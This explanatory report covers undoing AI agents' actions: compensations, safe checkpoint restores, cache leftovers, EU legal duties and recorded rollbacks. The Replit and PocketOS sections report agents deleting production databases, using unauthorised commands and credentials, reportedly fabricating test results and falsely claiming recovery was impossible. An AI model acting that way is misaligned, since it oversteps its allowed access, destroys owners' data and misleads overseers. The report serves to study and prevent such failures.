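When an agent acts on other systems, the order of steps matters. *Rollback on Failures*, a guide from Restate, which makes software for crash-resistant workflows, describes a program that registers the cancellation of a hotel booking before making the booking. In the opposite order, a crash between the two steps would leave the customer with a room that nothing was set to cancel. The drawback is that the software may try to cancel a booking that was never made, or cancel the same one twice. Restate therefore recommends that compensations,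 the actions that undo earlier steps, be idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Otherwise, a bank could reclaim the same 500 euros twice.

Some of the data needed for a compensation exists only after the action, such as the number that a payment system assigns to a transfer. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) therefore builds each compensation from both the logged request and the logged result. The bank can rely less on the result by giving each payment its own reference before sending it.

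The bank must also know whether the action happened. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records each intended action before contacting an outside service. If the system crashes before learning the result, it marks the outcome as unknown instead of retrying automatically. Where the service allows, it queries the service for the outcome. The bank should also check the outcome before compensating for an action, because reclaiming a refund that was never sent would take the customer's own money.

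Someone also has to authorise the reversal. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes that permission for an action should include permission for its compensation if the conditions for the action no longer hold. This would be convenient for the address change, where the compensation restores a stored value. It is harder to defend for the refund, because a manager who approved paying a customer 500 euros has not agreed to take the money back. The bank should require separate approval before taking money from the customer.

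### Reversing the address change and the refund

Suppose the investigation finds that the agent misread the customer's message, so B is wrong, and that she wasn't entitled to the refund. The bank stops the agent from acting on her account and removes B from the agent's memory. It then has to deal with the address, the payment and the email.

If an agent changes a customer's address from A to B, the bank should restore A only if nobody has changed the address since. Checking that the field still holds B helps, but it can miss a case in which an employee has since confirmed B with the customer and saved it again. A version number that goes up by one each time anyone saves the address detects this too. If the agent's change created version 18, the bank should restore A only if the address is still at version 18.

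| Record now | Likely explanation | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| B, version 18 | Nobody has touched it | Write A as version 19 |
| D, version 19 | The customer has moved again or corrected the error | Leave D |
| B, version 19 | An employee saved B again | Change nothing and ask the employee |

The software has to check the record and write A in a single database operation, or somebody could save a new address between the check and the write. Restoring A can also leave the record wrong. If the customer wrote to say she had moved, A is out of date, and an employee still has to enter the address she gave.

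To reverse the payment, the bank first checks its status. If the payment is still pending, the bank can cancel it. If the money has been sent, the bank can ask the receiving bank to return it or, where the law and its contract allow, deduct 500 euros from an amount it owes the customer. In each case, the original ledger entry stays and a new entry offsets it.

Suppose a bank's agent mistakenly changes a customer's address and makes a payment, then emails her. The bank can't take back the email once it has arrived, so it sends a correction. A saga reverses actions starting with the most recent, so it would begin with the email. Here the correction should go last, because it has to tell the customer whether the bank has restored her address and what will happen to the money. The bank can deal with the address and the payment at the same time, since neither depends on the other.

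The conversation log alone would support only part of this work.

| Task | What the log probably contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the address | B, and A if the lookup returned it | The value the agent actually overwrote, the version number and the current address |
| Recall or offset the payment | The amount, the receiving account and perhaps a payment number | Whether the payment has settled and whether someone has already reclaimed it |
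| Send a correction | The text and recipient of the first email | The outcome of the other two tasks |
| Show who allowed the refund | The agent's request | The manager's approval, unless the harness added it to the conversation |

An employee could use the log to write the correction and begin a recall, but restoring the address without checking the database would be unsafe. Stored state supplies most of the missing information if it includes old values, version numbers and approvals.

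### When restoring, forking or merging a run is safe

After dealing with the customer's record, the bank may want to restart the agent from a checkpoint. The restored agent could then repeat a payment in slightly different words. *ACRFence* (2026) addresses this danger by comparing the agent's new tool calls with the logged ones. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives exact conditions under which such a restart is safe, and also covers forking a run and merging the branches back together.

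In one example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for one purchase, chooses supplier R and authorises payment. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L, and merges that branch into the main run. The restored files don't record the school's approval or the payment to R, so the agent might ask for approval again or buy a second laptop.

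A restore, fork or merge is safe if it meets these conditions:

- Every action the software will still allow obeys the rules, counting everything it authorised before the restore.
- The task can always still finish.
- Every result that somebody still requires has a permitted way to finish. A result drops out only if the record shows that it is complete or that the party who required it has given it up.

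Under the last condition, removing options can be unsafe. If the school still wants the option to buy from either supplier, an agent that deletes the branch for R fails the task, even if everything left in the plan is permitted.

To check the conditions, the software needs a record, which the agent cannot change, of four facts:

- the structure of the task and its required results
- which tool calls refer to the same real action
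- what it has already authorised and how far each call has got
- which rules apply to a call that is under way during the restore

Zheng and colleagues prove that leaving out any of these can change the answer. For example, two records can contain the same calls and approvals but pair them differently, and a restore may be safe under only one of them. A conversation log with two similar requests to "approve the purchase" may not show whether they concern one laptop or two.

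The checker lists every permitted way for the task to finish and removes any that could leave a required result impossible. If none remain, it blocks the restore and produces a proof that no set of rules could make the restore safe. Otherwise, the remaining ways become the agent's new rules. The software switches to them in one step, so a tool call in progress follows only the old rules or only the new ones.

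Plans that are safe separately can be unsafe when merged. Suppose a company normally approves a software release before deploying it, but in an emergency may deploy first and file a report afterwards. A merged run has to keep both plans possible. Letting the agent deploy first makes it too late to get the approval the normal plan requires, while blocking deployment rules out the emergency plan, so the checker rejects the merge.

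Zheng and colleagues verified the core of their method in the proof checker Lean and ran 19 tests on the program. The guarantee applies only if every tool call passes through the trusted software and somebody has written down the task's rules and required results. That is realistic for a fixed refund procedure but much harder for an office agent that handles whatever its users ask.

For the bank's agent, the method would keep the manager's approval marked as used after a restore. If the restored agent reached the refund again, it would get the existing authorisation and the recorded result, and the customer would not receive a second 500 euros. The first 500 euros would stay in her account, because the checker controls what the agent may do next and does not reverse payments already made.

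## Actions that cannot or may not be undone

The bank can restore its customer's address and stop its agent from paying a second refund, but it can't always undo everything the agent did during the run. The first refund is in the customer's account, outside the bank's systems. Parts of a discarded run can also remain after a restore, and the law restricts some reversals that would otherwise work, because they would destroy records or evidence.

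### Payments repeated after a restore

Restoring an agent to a point before it made a payment removes the payment from the agent's context but does not reverse it, so the agent may pay again. Payment services usually prevent repeat payments by checking each request's unique reference and moving no money if they have already processed that reference. This works for ordinary programs, which send an identical request after a crash, but a language model writes the request again and may make up a new reference, so the service would treat it as a new payment.

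The experiment in *ACRFence* used the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected payments that reused a reference. In all ten trials that restored the agent to a checkpoint saved just before a payment, it issued the payment again under a new reference, and the bank accepted it. In ten trials without a restore, the agent never paid twice. A payee owed 500 dollars would receive 1,000, and each payment would look legitimate by itself.

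Ten trials with one model can't show how often this happens elsewhere, and the researchers placed the checkpoint where a repeat was most likely. The result also depends on the model choosing the reference. A bank could avoid much of the problem by having the harness derive the reference from the approved refund and store it where a restore can't change it. A restored agent that requested the same refund would then send the original reference.

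*ACRFence* also collected reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in 12 agent frameworks. None of the 12 enforced exactly-once execution (an action takes effect only once, however often the software retries it). CrewAI users reported duplicate emails, and users of the workflow tool n8n reported repeated charges. Google's documentation for its ADK framework warns that rewinding a session cannot undo external effects. Much of the evidence comes from bug reports and forum posts, which show that these faults occur but not how often. A restore can also let an agent reuse a single-use approval.

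The proposed remedy would log every irreversible tool call outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the logged ones. It would ignore details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that reflect intent, such as the amount and recipient. If the calls matched, the software would return the recorded result without running the new call. If they differed, it would block the new call until the agent explicitly started a separate branch.

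The researchers did not implement this remedy, and they acknowledge that the model comparing the calls could misclassify one. For example, the bank might owe one customer two separate refunds of 500 euros, and the second would look like a repeat of the first. Storing a case number with each refund would distinguish them more reliably than a model's judgment.

Commercial rewind products have the same limit. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a data security company that sells one, acknowledged this in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* In the same article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommended that agents leave critical changes to fixed scripts, which can also write an "undo file" describing the original state. This approach would suit the address change. For the refund, a script would help mainly because it can send the same reference on every retry.

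### Discarded text in the server's memory

For each token in a conversation, the server running a model computes numbers, called keys and values, that the model uses to process later tokens. Many servers keep these numbers in a key/value cache to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at each step. After an application deletes messages from its transcript, the server may still hold the numbers computed from them.

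*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether such leftovers affect what an agent does. In the main test, an agent had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient. Earlier in the session, it had explored a branch that named someone else, and the application had discarded that branch. The next request contained none of the discarded text.

The researchers ran each case twice, once with the leftover cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the remaining messages. They gave the model the same new text both times, so any difference in the result had to come from the cache. They tested seven open-weight models on nine variants each, for a total of 63 cases. The agent chose the wrong recipient in 25 cases with the leftover cache and in none with the rebuilt cache.

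Two models chose wrongly in all nine of their cases, a third did so in six cases, a fourth in one, and the other three never did. Even when the discarded text only stated a recipient and gave no instruction, the agent chose wrongly in seven of 21 cases. When the researchers replaced the wrong name in the cache with neutral text of the same length, all 25 errors disappeared, which is strong evidence that the name caused them.

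A proper rollback function didn't help. LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, has a "time travel" feature that returns a run to an earlier checkpoint. Zhang and Yang confirmed that it had removed the discarded branch from the stored conversation, but the agent still chose wrongly in 25 of 45 cases across five models. The feature comes with no guarantee about the server's cache. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced the errors to 14 of 45, but rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the last valid message or restoring an earlier copy worked reliably.

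The fault occurs only if a session keeps its cache across the rollback. Server software such as vLLM can match cached work to the exact text of a new request, so it does not bring back deleted text. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown, so a bank that uses a hosted model shouldn't assume either the presence or absence of the fault.

The conversation log can mislead an investigator if the application has removed part of the conversation. Suppose the bank's agent drafts a letter to address B, a checking program rejects the draft, and the application removes it. If the agent later uses B in another letter, an investigator who reads only the remaining conversation will find no source for B and may conclude that the model invented it.

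Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the record of a rollback link the restored files, transcript and memory to the server's session and cache. If a provider hides its cache, the harness should record this and resend the conversation without relying on stored server state. The rollback must also undo any unfinished writes to the agent's persistent memory, or a later run could load them.

### Replit's database deletion

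A false statement from an agent about recovery can do almost as much damage as an incomplete restore. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose tools build and host apps. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent changes. The agent then told Lemkin, incorrectly, that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data manually.

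Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, told IT Brew that checkpoints had reversed the mistake and that the agent had "hallucinated" when it said restoring was impossible. Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions and by automatically separating development and production databases.

The published evidence of what the agent did comes largely from Lemkin's posts and the agent's answers, in which it admitted running unauthorised commands. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent had also reportedly fabricated data and test results. A regulated firm would need the affected database's log to establish which command ran and when.

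According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the app's files, its development database and the agent's memory, but leaves the production database unchanged. For production data, Replit keeps a continuous history, for seven days by default, and a user can restore the database to any second within that period. The bank's customer complained exactly seven days after her address changed, so under the default setting the old address would have been about to disappear from the history.

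After restoring a production database on Replit, a user can restore it to an even earlier point but cannot return to a later one. Replit also lets users view old data without restoring it, which is better for correcting a single record. An employee could find the record's old value in the history and enter it as a new change, without affecting other customers' records.

### PocketOS's production database

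PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task that concerned a test environment. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, reports that the agent hit a problem with login credentials and decided by itself to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from an unrelated file and sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the database. The request also deleted PocketOS's backups, which were stored on the same volume.

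This incident left better evidence than Replit's. Crane and Railway both published the request, including the volume's identifier, so nobody disputes what ran. When Crane asked the agent why it had made the request, it wrote a long confession listing the safety rules it had broken. The confession got most of the attention, but the request is much stronger evidence.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, then spent a day helping rental companies reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

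On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up backups. The recovered data probably came from these, though Abdelwahab does not say so outright. Anything the rental companies had entered in the old copy since the deletion would still have needed merging with the recovered data.

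Whether this deletion could be undone depended partly on how the agent made it. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a deletion on 13 April, an employee had told another customer that such deletions were permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions made through the interface.

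In both incidents, early information about recovery was too pessimistic. The bank's staff should therefore check any claim that data is gone with the company that stores it, rather than accept the agent's answer, and ask that company to preserve any remaining copies. They should not count on a recovery like PocketOS's, because Railway's published terms did not promise to recover data deleted this way.

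### Legal duties to stop, correct and restore

The rules for AI systems, clinical records and financial firms require several things that people might loosely call reversibility. Each leaves something in place.

| Duty | Main rules | What it may leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to stop or override the system | AI Act, Article 14; the kill function for EU trading algorithms | Letters already sent, orders already executed |
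| Correct a record without hiding the original entry | Part 11; ICH E6(R3); draft GMP Annex 11 | A dose the patient has already taken |
| Re-create the original record | SEC Rule 17a-4, under the audit-trail option | The trade that the record describes |
| Restore data and reconcile it | DORA | Payments made before the restore |
| Correct inaccurate personal data | GDPR | A letter already posted to the wrong address |

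None of these rules requires all of an agent's actions to be reversible. Article 14 comes closest, but it applies only to high-risk systems and mentions reversing an output as one option alongside disregarding or overriding it.

There is still a good argument that Article 14 sometimes requires a way to reverse an output. If a lending agent sends refusals without waiting for a loan officer, she can oversee it effectively only if she can reopen the applications, which is possible because the bank can withdraw its own decisions. The argument is weaker for a mistaken sale of Mrs Ortiz's shares, because a general duty to reverse the sale would take them from a buyer who did nothing wrong.

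The AI Act treats irreversibility as a reason for caution when the Commission considers adding uses to the high-risk list. An organisation can apply the same reasoning to its own tools by letting an agent change an address immediately if the old value is saved, but holding a payment or deletion until someone has checked it.

The rules on records also restrict how an organisation may roll back. Suppose a trial sponsor finds that an agent entered wrong doses this morning and restores the whole database to last night's copy. This corrects the doses but erases the wrong entries. Unless a separate audit trail survived, the sponsor has breached Part 11's rule against obscuring earlier information. A broker has a similar problem if rewinding an agent's session deletes the only copy of a client's instruction.

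### Article 73(6) and changes after a serious incident

The AI Act also limits changes to the AI system itself. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include incidents that cause death or serious harm to health, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning about the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

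Under paragraph 6, the provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that "may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes", the provider must first inform the authorities of the planned change. The paragraph doesn't require it to wait for their permission.

The quickest way to repair an agent can destroy evidence. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects every applicant over 50 because of a note in its persistent memory. Its provider could delete the note and restart the agent from an older checkpoint within minutes. The agent might then behave properly, but the authorities would have lost the note that explained the rejections.

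| Step | Does it alter the AI system? | Sensible timing |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the agent's access to the applicant database | Not if its session and memory stay intact | At once |
| Reopen the rejected applications through new entries | No | At once |
| Copy the logs, memory, instructions and model version | No | Before any change to the agent |
| Delete the note from the agent's memory | Yes | After copying it and informing the authorities |
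| Replace the model or restore an older checkpoint | Yes | After copying the current state and informing the authorities |

Paragraph 6 therefore shouldn't delay help for the applicants, because it protects the AI system as evidence, not the applications, which are records in the employer's database. When reopening the applications, the employer should still add entries rather than overwrite the rejections, since overwriting them would remove evidence of what the agent did.

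Paragraph 6 serves its purpose better if its limit covers repairs made as corrective action as well as investigations. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Commission's draft guidance as prohibiting such changes during the investigation unless the provider informs the authorities. The wording gives some support to a narrower reading that leaves repairs out, because it names corrective action separately and attaches the limit to an "investigation which involves altering" the system. But under that reading the limit would achieve very little, since a provider could call almost any change a repair.

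Paragraph 6 begins with what happens after the report, so it is also unclear whether the limit covers the days before it. A provider that used those days to wipe an agent's session would struggle to explain why. The safest course is to preserve a copy as soon as anyone suspects a serious incident, and to mention any urgent change in the first report. The European Commission put the draft guidance out for comment in September 2025 (*AI Act*, 2025), and no final version appears to have followed.

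The duty in Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027, although the online guide artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's rules for those systems now apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

### Recording the rollback

The safest way to satisfy these rules is to log every rollback as a new event and keep all earlier entries. When the bank restores an address or rewinds its agent, it adds an entry to the log.

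The log entry for a rollback should record who ordered it, when and why, and the point the software returned to. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the entry also lists the effects that had already taken place, which for the bank would be the payment and the email. Without that list, an employee could take "rollback successful" to mean that the money had come back.

In the bank's event log, the agent's email to the customer was event 5. The correction could continue like this:

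| Event | Address | Approval | Refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. The agent emails the customer | B | 500 euros, used | 500 euros |
| 6. An employee restores the old address | A | 500 euros, used | 500 euros |
| 7. The harness rewinds the agent's session to event 1 | A | 500 euros, used | 500 euros |
| 8. The receiving bank returns the money | A | 500 euros, used | 0 euros |
| 9. The bank emails a correction | A | 500 euros, used | 0 euros |

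If the bank instead deleted events 2 to 5, its log would immediately show address A and no refund. The log would contradict the payment ledger until the money came back. Even after that, it would not show that the bank had address B on file for a week. The customer needs that information if any of her letters went there.
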